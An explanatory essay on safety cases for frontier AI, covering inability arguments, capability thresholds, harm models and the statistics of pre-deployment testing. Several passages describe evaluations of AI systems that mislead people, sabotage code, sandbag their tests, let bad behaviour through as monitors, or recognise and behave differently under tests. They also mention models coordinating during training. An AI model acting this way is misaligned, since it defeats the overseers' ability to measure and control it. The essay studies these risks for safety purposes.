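# Safety cases for AI catastrophes when no model shows how the harm would come about

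## Safety cases, capability evaluations and models of harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and in several of these industries a regulator must approve the case before the plant may open. Since 2024 AI developers, academics and governments have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Their main concern is catastrophic events, which kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars of damage. Engineers know in some detail how a reactor accident unfolds, but nobody has a tested account of how an AI system's abilities would lead to deaths and losses on that scale.

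### Claim, argument and evidence

Every safety case contains a claim, some evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Good test results are not a safety case without an argument that a system with those results would be safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) also ask developers to state the scope within which the argument holds, and reviewers to start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

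Take, as a simplified example, a nuclear reactor whose operator claims that a burst coolant pipe will almost never lead to damage in the core. The operator cannot test this by bursting pipes in a working reactor, so the claim has to come apart into smaller ones, each with its own evidence:

- Pipes of this type rarely burst. (Inspection records, tests on the metal, the history of similar pipes.)
- If one does burst, emergency pumps start and deliver enough water. (Pump tests, flow calculations.)
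- If those pumps fail, a second set takes over, and no single fault can disable both. (Wiring plans, records of drills.)
- The crew recognises the leak and does not switch the pumps off by mistake. (Exercises in a mock control room.)

These sub-claims follow the course of the accident, which engineers diagram in two standard ways. An event tree starts from the burst pipe and branches at each safety system, according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts from the damaged core and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could have produced it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A reviewer who has the trees can check the safety case against them for missing branches.

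Several industries adopted safety cases after disasters. The British nuclear industry did so in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and builders of high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, in which 72 people died. The change reflected a view that the regulator should set a goal and the company, which knows its own technology better, should work out how to reach it and prove that it has. This approach is attractive for AI because the field changes so fast.

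An official review after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, not because anyone has conclusive evidence that they work. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has also objected that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is.

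### How the method reached frontier AI

Much of the vocabulary for AI safety cases comes from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper requires the developer to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below an acceptable limit, such as 0.1%. It sorts the arguments for this into four kinds: inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe), control (it could not do so under the restrictions placed on it), trustworthiness (it could but will not) and deference (credible AI advisers vouch for it).

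The inability argument is the simplest and the one that early AI safety cases rely on. Clymer and colleagues compare it to the claim that an infant who cannot yet walk will not steal a diamond, even if the diamond is unguarded. A red team (people who play the adversary) first lists the ways in which the system, or someone using it, could bring about the catastrophe. Nobody can safely test whether a system can build a biological weapon, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless or partial tasks that any system capable of building one could do. One example from Clymer and colleagues is a set of questions about bioweapon development, with a pass mark of 50%. The developers then train the system further on the proxy tasks to draw out any ability that ordinary prompting would miss, which is called elicitation. If the system still fails, they infer that it could not carry out the dangerous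 strategy either. They must also argue that the system will stay incapable while in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the people it stands in for.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI system that anyone with a free online account may use. They mean only to show the form of a safety case and do not vouch for the substance. The top claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The sub-claims are that it does not cross any of several "red lines", each of them a dangerous capability. The evidence includes test results, a report by outside red-teamers, a consultation with experts on where the lines should lie, and a forecast of how far users might improve the system after release. These sub-claims list things the system cannot do, whereas those in the reactor case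 trace an accident from the burst pipe to the core.

Governments and companies took an interest early. Anthropic had written "affirmative cases" into its plans for more capable models, and Google DeepMind had made a safety case one of its deployment safeguards, as the AI Security Institute noted in *Safety cases at AISI*, the announcement of its own programme of work for 2024. The institute is the British government body that evaluates frontier AI systems; until February 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute. It proposed to write sketches, which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system, and templates, which are rough arguments for developers to fill in. The AI Security Institute's *Safety Cases* page records what came of it:

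| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Template for an inability argument about cyberattacks |
| January 2025 | Sketch of a control argument |
| February 2025 | General paper on safety cases as a scalable approach |
| May 2025 | Sketch of an argument from debate, a method that uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems |
| June 2025 | Example of a case for safeguards against misuse |

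The cyber template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) splits its main claim by attacker, method and target, so it covers some factors beyond the AI system itself. The AI Security Institute called it a proof of concept that covers only some of the arguments a full case would need. Early in the programme, Institute staff Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that they did not yet know how to make robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, and so could not write full and correct safety cases.

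Some people from the older safety-case tradition think the AI version misses the purpose of a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. AI developers too often test the finished system, find nothing wrong and base their safety argument on that. Feakins and colleagues think the work should begin with identifying hazards, but they admit that it is unclear which hazards a frontier AI safety case should identify.

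### Evaluations and thresholds

These tests are mostly capability evaluations, which here measure what an AI system can do, and how well, to judge whether it could contribute to severe harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out an early version of the idea. They separate tests of what a system can do from tests of what it is inclined to do, which they call alignment evaluations. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, help with weapons, long-range planning and the ability of a system to copy itself and pay for its own computing. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these, but evaluators mostly score capabilities one at a time, and the risk from a combination is not simply the sum of the scores.

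A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and companies have since published frameworks that include such thresholds. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds covers a system that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats.

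Thresholds are convenient for a safety case because a developer can check whether a system is below them. But Buhl and colleagues class them as proxy objectives, which stand in for risk without measuring it. A developer who relies on thresholds must therefore also argue that a system below them is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way. That argument needs some account of what happens outside the test.

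### From capability to harm

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. In the international standard that Feakins and colleagues use, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability of the harm combined with its severity. A capability is a hazard rather than a risk, because nobody can assign it a probability or severity of harm without specifying where the system is, who is using it and against what. Jackson and colleagues write that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves", and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, conclude that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The DeepMind threshold is an example because, as Habli and colleagues remark, a biological attack also requires a non-expert who wants to hurt people and has the means to use what the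 system supplies.

The chain from an AI system's capabilities to harm has six links: capabilities, deployment, actors, targets, defences and damage. Suppose a system can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals use. Deployment determines who can use that ability, with which tools and under what monitoring. The actors may be criminals, a state, or the AI system itself if it acts against its developers' wishes. They choose targets, which have defences such as up-to-date software, spare copies of patient records and staff who can work from paper for a few days. The same capability can cause very different amounts of damage. An attack on one hospital with good backups may disrupt it for a week, whereas the same attack on a supplier that many hospitals share could close emergency departments across a region.

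Uplift from AI, meaning the increase in an attacker's chance of success or in the damage they can do, can arise at several points in an attack. Jackson and colleagues report that in cyberattacks, AI may make single steps more likely to succeed, raise the number of attacks, let novices attempt what only experts could do before, or help coordinate the stages. The mix of these effects varies by scenario, so the same gain on a test could matter a great deal in one scenario and hardly at all in another.

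A harm model is a representation of this whole chain, from capabilities and deployment, through people, targets and defences, to the damage done. Several neighbouring terms cover less, or something different:

| Term | What it contains | The hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who or what might cause harm, and by what general means | Criminals use an AI system to write ransomware |
| Risk pathway | One step-by-step route to one harm | A stolen password, access to the network, locked records, cancelled operations |
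| Quantified risk model | Numbers for the likelihood and damage along one or more pathways | Attempts per year, chance of success at each step, cost of a success |
| Harm model | The whole chain, with every link in place | The AI system and its users, the hospitals and their defences, the patients who come to harm |
| Simulation | A model that runs forward in time | Attackers change tactics as hospitals repair their software |

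People in the field use these terms more loosely than the table does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that risk modelling has no universally accepted definition. Touzet and colleagues reserve "threat modelling" for cases that usually involve an adversary who intends harm, while many writers on AI safety use "threat model" for almost any bad outcome. "Simulation" also needs care because it can refer to a Monte Carlo simulation, a standard tool of risk analysis. The analyst replaces each uncertain number with a range, and a computer draws from the ranges thousands of times to show how the total varies. In its usual form, this only repeats the arithmetic of a quantified risk model and does not represent how attackers and defenders react to one another.

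A safety case also differs from a harm model. Touzet and colleagues point out that the writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that would make the claim of safety credible, whereas the modeller tries to set out how harm could come about. The modeller's results can serve as evidence in the safety case, much as the reactor trees do.

Little such modelling exists for AI. Touzet and colleagues surveyed public work in late 2025 and found that risk estimates largely stopped at measuring capabilities, and that published scenarios did not usually cover the full route from hazard to harm. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues cited a handful of methods and some quantified models of cyberattacks, but still described the field as nascent. Developers therefore test capabilities, while a safety case is an argument about harm, and the steps between the two are largely unmodelled. This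 leaves open whether test results can support a claim about harm without a model of those steps, and what a safety case is worth if they cannot.

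## Why separate capability scores do not add up to a verdict on danger

Most capability evaluations score one skill at a time, so a developer who uses the scores in a safety case has to say which combinations of them would be dangerous. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, ran a team at Anthropic that built tests for sabotage by AI systems. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), he explained why the team gave up its first approach of testing narrow skills separately and setting a threshold for each.

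A task could be trivial or impossible depending on how the team set it up. An AI system can easily mislead a novice who trusts it and does not much care about the answer, but it may fail to mislead an expert. Two copies of a system can easily coordinate without communicating if they share a lot of context, but they cannot do so if they share none. A pass or a fail therefore reflects the tester's choices as well as the system's ability, and the team did not know which version of a task was closest to a real attack.

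It was also unclear which part of a real attack is hard. Duvenaud recalled that Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the tests, stressed the patience not to attack too early. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, stressed subterfuge. If the tests leave out the hard part, a system could pass them all and still be unable to carry out an attack.

The thresholds caused the most difficulty, because the team would have had to argue that hacking is a worry only when a system reaches certain levels of skill at hacking, planning, and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access. In an interview published in March 2025 on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Duvenaud compared this to saying that a bank robber needs "level four lockpicking and level five social engineering". Robbers do not have to combine skills in the way the tester expects, since one who can talk a clerk into opening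 the door does not need to pick the lock.

### Boxes and regions

If each skill is given a score, every possible system is a point in a space with one dimension per skill. In a given deployment, some of these points are dangerous, and the shape of the region they form depends on how attacks work. Thresholds on separate skills can only mark out a box in this space. If the dangerous region is not a box, the thresholds will miss dangerous systems or flag harmless ones, and often both.

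Judging danger from separate capability scores is nonetheless common. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) tells evaluators to identify the critical capabilities and decide, before testing starts, the level at which each becomes dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends capability as a measure because it is easier to evaluate than risk.

Suppose there are exactly two ways to rob the bank. A robber needs either lockpicking of at least level 4 and planning of at least level 2, or just social engineering at level 5. If each of the three skills runs from level 0 to level 5, 76 of the 216 possible skill profiles are dangerous.

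| Rule for raising the alarm | Profiles flagged | Dangerous profiles missed | Harmless profiles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockpicking 4 and social engineering 5 | 12 | 64 | 0 |
| Lockpicking 4 or social engineering 5 | 96 | 0 | 20 |
| Lockpicking 4 with planning 2, or social engineering 5 | 76 | 0 | 0 |

A system that scores 4 on lockpicking and 2 on planning can rob the bank with no social engineering skill, and so can a system that scores 5 on social engineering and has no other skill. A tester who raises the alarm only when a system reaches both lockpicking 4 and social engineering 5 will miss both systems. Raising the alarm at either score catches them, but also produces some false alarms, all for systems that are good at lockpicking but cannot plan.

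But the "or" rule works only because the tester knew both routes in advance. If there is a third route that requires planning 3 and social engineering 3, the same rule misses 24 dangerous profiles, including four with no skill above level 3. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that several moderate abilities may be enough when a suitable workflow combines them, and that a narrow ability can matter a great deal if it operates through a powerful interface. Lowering the social engineering threshold to 3 would catch the missed profiles, but the rule would then also flag 44 of the 116 harmless ones. Thresholds low enough to catch every dangerous system will also catch systems that people use every day, and the developer will then need some other argument for deploying those.

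### Counting the combinations

The number of capability combinations grows quickly even if evaluators record only whether a system has each capability, and not its level. Ten capabilities, one more than the nine that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a full account of danger would need a verdict on every one.

If adding a capability never makes a bundle less dangerous, the evaluators need to list only the minimal dangerous bundles, meaning those that would become safe if they lost any one capability. Every larger bundle that contains one of these is also dangerous. In the original robbery, the minimal dangerous bundles are social engineering alone and lockpicking with planning.

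With ten capabilities, the list of minimal bundles can have up to 252 entries. No minimal bundle can contain another, and Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the largest such collection is the set of all 252 bundles of five. A real type of attack might have only a dozen minimal bundles, but the evaluators would still have to find them. They would also need a separate list for each deployment setting. Five kinds of user, four levels of access to tools and three levels of monitoring make 60 settings, with up to 15,120 entries in total.

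Dangerous capabilities can also be spread across several systems. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a model with detailed knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which becomes much riskier if it can interact with a second model that is good at planning. A developer who tests only the first model will see only some of the capabilities that create the risk. The paper adds that deception could help a model evade capability evaluations. The model's scores for all its other capabilities would then be unreliable.

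The assumption that more capability never reduces danger is reasonable for a deliberate attacker in a fixed setting, because attackers can ignore abilities they do not need. It is much weaker for accidents, since a system that can delete files but cannot tell a backup from a duplicate is more dangerous than one that can do both. It also fails when defenders use the same system, because the ability to find software flaws helps people repair them. And a developer may respond to a new capability by tightening access or monitoring, which changes the deployment setting and therefore the whole list. Where the assumption fails, the short list no longer determines the dangerous region, and evaluators must reach 1,024 separate verdicts.

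### The same system in different hands

Deployment settings differ most obviously in who uses the system. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs of the ladder are the resources the actor can use to reach it: expertise, money, materials, staff, equipment and access. A novice starts with few rungs, an expert has more, and a state may have nearly all of them, while AI supplies some of those that are missing.

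An AI system would get the same score for its knowledge of uranium enrichment whether its user was a novice, an expert or a state, but its help would not be equally useful to each. An explanation of enrichment is of no practical use to a novice, who has neither centrifuges nor uranium. An expert may already know what the explanation contains, and may also lack the equipment and uranium. A state with nuclear scientists and a civilian nuclear industry could use technical help to save time, and perhaps to make its work harder to detect.

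In the robbery example, the user's own skills count towards the bundle, so what the system must supply depends on the user. A locksmith, for instance, needs only a system that can plan. A gifted con artist can already rob the bank alone, so the system doesn't make the robbery possible, though it might let the con artist rob more banks. A system is therefore dangerous with a given user when the two together have every capability in some minimal bundle. One set of thresholds can be right for all users only if the developer sets it for the most capable of them, and almost any help might complete the bundle for that user.

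CSIS also reports evidence from biology that a gain at one step need not carry through to the outcome. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it may understate how much later systems can help a novice. In August 2026 researchers reported that they had used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. Besides specially trained models, these researchers had expertise, DNA synthesis and a laboratory, which a novice with the same models would lack.

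The ladder is an analogy, and CSIS does not measure how many rungs any actor has or how high any gate stands. It recommends that government agencies develop separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states, and that evaluators also ask whether a capability helps defenders. After a breach in July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

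### Testing the whole task

Evaluators can avoid mapping the region if they test the system they actually have on something close to the whole attack. They do not need to know which skills matter or how they combine, because the system brings its full bundle to the test and either succeeds or does not. This is the direction that Duvenaud's team took. It ended up with four evaluations, which asked whether a system could:

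- lead a person to a bad decision without looking too suspicious
- sabotage code while it appears to be improving it
- hide dangerous capabilities from its testers, which researchers call sandbagging
- let bad behaviour through when its job is to monitor other systems.

The team gave the people in these tests real goals and built the expected safeguards into the tests, including an overseer who checks the system's work in the decision and code tests. It also tried to give the system many openings, such as large codebases, so that the testers would not have to guess its strategy. In the decision test, people made worse choices but also found the assistant more suspicious. Duvenaud still called the evaluations "toy" in an important sense and said they did not settle where the thresholds should be.

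One advantage of including the overseer in the evaluation is that the result specifies the conditions under which it holds. Duvenaud told Filan that he expected to conclude, for example, that a system of a given capability needs at least a certain level of oversight when it helps write code. The developer then has to make sure that customers provide that oversight, and Duvenaud was not sure how it could.

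METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, had come to test whole tasks for similar reasons. Its co-founder Beth Barnes told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that it is hard to know which capability is holding a system back. People have often been wrong about this, and systems have passed tests that were supposed to require general intelligence. Exams are also a poorer guide to AI systems than to people. A medical exam predicts fairly well how good a doctor someone will be, but much less well how a model will do the job. METR therefore starts with a scenario in which something very bad happens, works out what the AI system would have to do, and turns those activities into tasks. The most realistic task might take several weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars to run, so evaluators look for shorter and cheaper tasks that preserve as much of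 it as possible.

Each of these steps can go wrong. Barnes described an Anthropic engineer who scored nothing on a trial task because he spent all his time on an ambitious plan that failed, when a few simple improvements would have earned points. A task that worked on a researcher's laptop may be impossible in a data centre because another service blocks the traffic as automated. Evaluators can find such faults by having people attempt the task, but AI systems have different strengths and may hit problems that no human tester did. Tasks that need rare expertise or physical experiments are particularly slow and expensive to check.

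Cybersecurity is the easiest field for this kind of test because the whole attack takes place on computers. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) criticises the usual exercises, in which a system solves an isolated puzzle to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It instead gives the system a foothold in a simulated company network with several machines and tests whether it can compromise more of the network. But each run fixes the network, the defences and the starting point, so a system that fails might still succeed against a hospital with older software or a more careless administrator.

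### From a clean test to a year of use

Even a realistic test covers only a tiny part of what the system will do after release. Duvenaud's team tried to account for this by collecting statistics from single interactions, simulating a year of deployment with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and working backwards to an acceptable test score, which turned out to be demanding.

Suppose a system completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that. After 3,000 failure-free trials, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 300,000 uses in a year would produce about 300 failures.

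If one failure would be a catastrophe, the developer needs a bound on the chance of any failure at all:

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 300,000 uses, at most | Chance of at least one failure, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 | almost 100% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.3 | 26% |
| 90 million | 1 in 30 million | 0.01 | 1% |

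Showing that the yearly chance of a failure is at most 1% takes about 90 million trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of uses in a year. This ratio is the same for a deployment of any size, so testing a popular chatbot would take 300 times its yearly traffic. When each trial is a whole task that takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, even 3,000 trials would be infeasible.

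Clean results still have some value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research laboratory, calculates that 299 clean trials keep the chance of wrongly passing a system with a 1% failure rate below 5%. A common public test set with 520 prompts is therefore large enough to test for fairly frequent harms, but it is almost useless for rare ones. When the question is whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, 520 clean answers multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

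Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's example, a team draws out the harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by that team is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful behaviour, when the prompts have to distinguish a harmful-behaviour rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. The percentages are invented, and to measure them for a catastrophic behaviour, testers would need systems already known to be dangerous in that way. Kaur also warns against judging a team by its success rate alone, because a team that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems learns nothing from a failure.

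### Why the trials are not independent and identical

The table unrealistically assumes that all trials and uses have the same failure rate, and that the outcome of one does not affect the outcome of another.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, 10,000 times each. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely words. Over the 10,000 attempts, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording had an even larger effect, and for one request a harmless-looking change of phrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

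Such variation is a problem because testers cannot, before release, draw their prompts at random from the ones that users will send. If they could, the bound would apply to the average rate. Attackers also try many wordings and keep the one that works, rather than choosing at random.

Testers often create dependence themselves by repeating the same scenarios. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 trials. But if the scenario largely determines the result, the number of independent trials is closer to 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

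Failures after release can share a cause because every copy of a system has the same weaknesses. Once one user finds a way to misuse it, thousands can use the same method. Copies may also interact. CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI models coordinated with one another during training, weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. If there is a 1% chance that an event absent from every test will make the system fail in the coming year, the yearly risk is at least 1%, even after 90 million trials without a failure.

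A system that recognises tests poses the hardest problem, because it may behave well in all of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a detector built from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations as evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations. This shows that a system could tell the difference, though it would not necessarily act on it. Duvenaud raised the related possibility of a system that waits for its best opportunity among hundreds of thousands, which a long run of clean trials would not rule out.

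### Forecasts of rare behaviour

Since 2025 several groups have tried to predict rare failures without running a test as large as the deployment. A prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability, *p*, for each prompt in a test, then study how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. When transformed to −log(−log *p*), the highest values fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it to a much larger deployment.

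In one study, researchers used a test of 900 prompts to predict the worst prompt among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a problem will appear at all, but it is a wide margin of error for a safety case that has to show risk stays under a fixed limit. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and the study did not include attackers who adapt to the system.

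Estimating the probability for each prompt takes many samples if the tester has to wait for a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues make such answers more common by altering the model's internal activity, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce equally good estimates, and can detect probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. It requires access to the model's internal workings, and so far the researchers have tried it only on fairly small models and single questions, not on agents that carry out long tasks.

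Williams and colleagues at OpenAI bring the test closer to real use. They take past conversations with an earlier model and replace its last reply with one from the new model. An automated grader counts how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurs, and they compare these predicted rates with the rates observed after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

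When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. That comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour for which the usual set exists; over all 20 kinds, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91), and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation's largest miss was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The researchers expected this in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but it occurred in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering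 might remove.

These are rates of undesirable answers and actions, most of which hurt nobody. The researchers acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Old conversations may also fail to bring out behaviour that depends on tools or abilities the earlier model lacked, and those additions would be the most likely to make a new combination of capabilities dangerous.

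A system may also fail in a way that no tester has seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical method that ecologists could use to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. Here the animals are AI outputs and the species are types of failure. Many unseen types probably remain if new ones keep turning up, but few probably remain if testers have seen only familiar ones for a long time. The method gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a new type of failure. Testers can check this bound as often as they like and stop testing when it is low enough.

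In records of coding agents with 538 types of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound on the chance of a new failure below 10%. That is still far above the probabilities in a safety case for catastrophes, and the bound doesn't measure how much damage a new failure would do. It is also valid only if the sessions are drawn independently from the tasks that users will bring, or from a mixture that differs from them in a known way. Li and colleagues explain that if the rate of new failures could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials would carry no information about future ones, and the problem would be "hopeless". A developer who gives the system new tools, or releases it to a new group of users, may cause such a change.

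## Arguing that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe

To argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, a developer must show that the catastrophe requires a certain ability and that the system lacks it. The developer then does not have to estimate how often the system misbehaves or run 90 million clean trials, because the system will lack the ability however many people use it.

This inability argument has six premises:

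| Premise | Does it need a harm model? |
|---|---|
| The developer knows the relevant risk pathways | Yes, because the pathways run through actors, targets and defences as well as the AI system |
| Each pathway requires an ability that the system may lack | In part: the developer must know the pathway well enough to rule out ways round that step |
| A proxy task measures the ability | In part: the developer must know what the real step involves, but not the rest of the chain |
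| Testers drew out the system's best performance | Only to decide how hard to try, which depends on who the attackers are |
| The system failed the task | Not for the score, but the pass mark depends on what an attacker could do with a given score |
| Warning signs will appear before the ability does | No, but it needs an account of how abilities develop in training |

The last premise matters because developers test at intervals. Google DeepMind, for example, sets "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the capability threshold.

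All six premises have to hold. A developer who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, can be only about 74% sure that all six hold.

### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues wrote their cyber template to spell out an argument that developers were already making implicitly when they relied on test results. It starts with a general claim of safety and works down to claims that a tester can check:

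1. The system poses no unacceptable risk overall.
2. It poses no unacceptable cyber risk. (Separate safety cases would cover weapons, loss of control and other dangers.)
3. The risk is acceptable for both conventional and novel cyberattacks.
4. The system does not enable any of a list of conventional attacks. In the worked example, it cannot bring a technical non-expert up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
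5. It scores below set thresholds on two suites of hacking puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
6. The puzzles and thresholds are good stand-ins for the real attack.
7. The scores reflect what the system can do, so neither careless testing nor deliberate underperformance has lowered them.

Most of the evidence supports the last three claims. It includes test results, experiments on how well people of different skill levels do at the puzzles, expert opinion, and records of how the testers tried to raise the scores. The top claim contains no number because Goemans and colleagues thought that linking test results to a numerical risk limit would suggest more rigour than was yet possible.

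The fourth claim depends most on knowledge of how attacks cause harm. Developers only have to test the "easiest" attacks on the list, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for AI. A system could be excellent at finding flaws in code and still fail at routine tasks that any novice attacker can manage.

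Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer instead promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. This is a plan for responding to harm and does not show that the system is unable to cause it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm may come faster than the response, that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down, and that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to copy.

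The template also measures uplift only as a gain in skill. It leaves for later work the possibility that AI makes attacks larger or more frequent, or carries them out by itself. Goemans and colleagues write that "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases is whether a developer has found all the relevant risk models and run enough kinds of test.

### Assumptions that developers leave unstated

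Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published two papers on these premises in late 2024. In the first, *Declare and Justify*, they point out that when a system fails its proxy tasks, evaluators conclude that it is safe to deploy, usually without stating their assumptions.

For an existing system, Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare and justify three assumptions: that they have considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation was adequate. Forecasts about future systems need seven:

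- the developer has considered the threats that the next systems will pose
- the proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities, which are meant to serve as warning signs
- the dangerous abilities cannot develop without these precursors
- evaluators have drawn the precursors out fully
- the gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for a test to fall inside it
- the developer is tracking everything that makes systems more capable
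- the forecasts built on all this are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers could probably manage the tracking, but that nobody can currently give a rigorous justification for the claims about the precursors and the gap. They propose that regulators require a published list of assumptions with a justification for each. Regulators would have outside experts review the list and would halt development if the justifications were inadequate.

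A proxy task can support this kind of safety case only if success at the proxy is *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. Most exams don't meet that standard. A driving theory test may be a good test if people who pass it tend to drive well. But a safety case would need everyone who fails the test to be unable to drive, and plenty of people can drive well without knowing the stopping distances.

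*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains why tests give lower bounds on ability more readily than upper bounds. A system that exploits a software flaw can do at least that, but one that fails might have succeeded if it had been tested differently. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. When researchers on another project gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools that help a model work through a task, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Google DeepMind's score for one model on a test of AI research ability similarly rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

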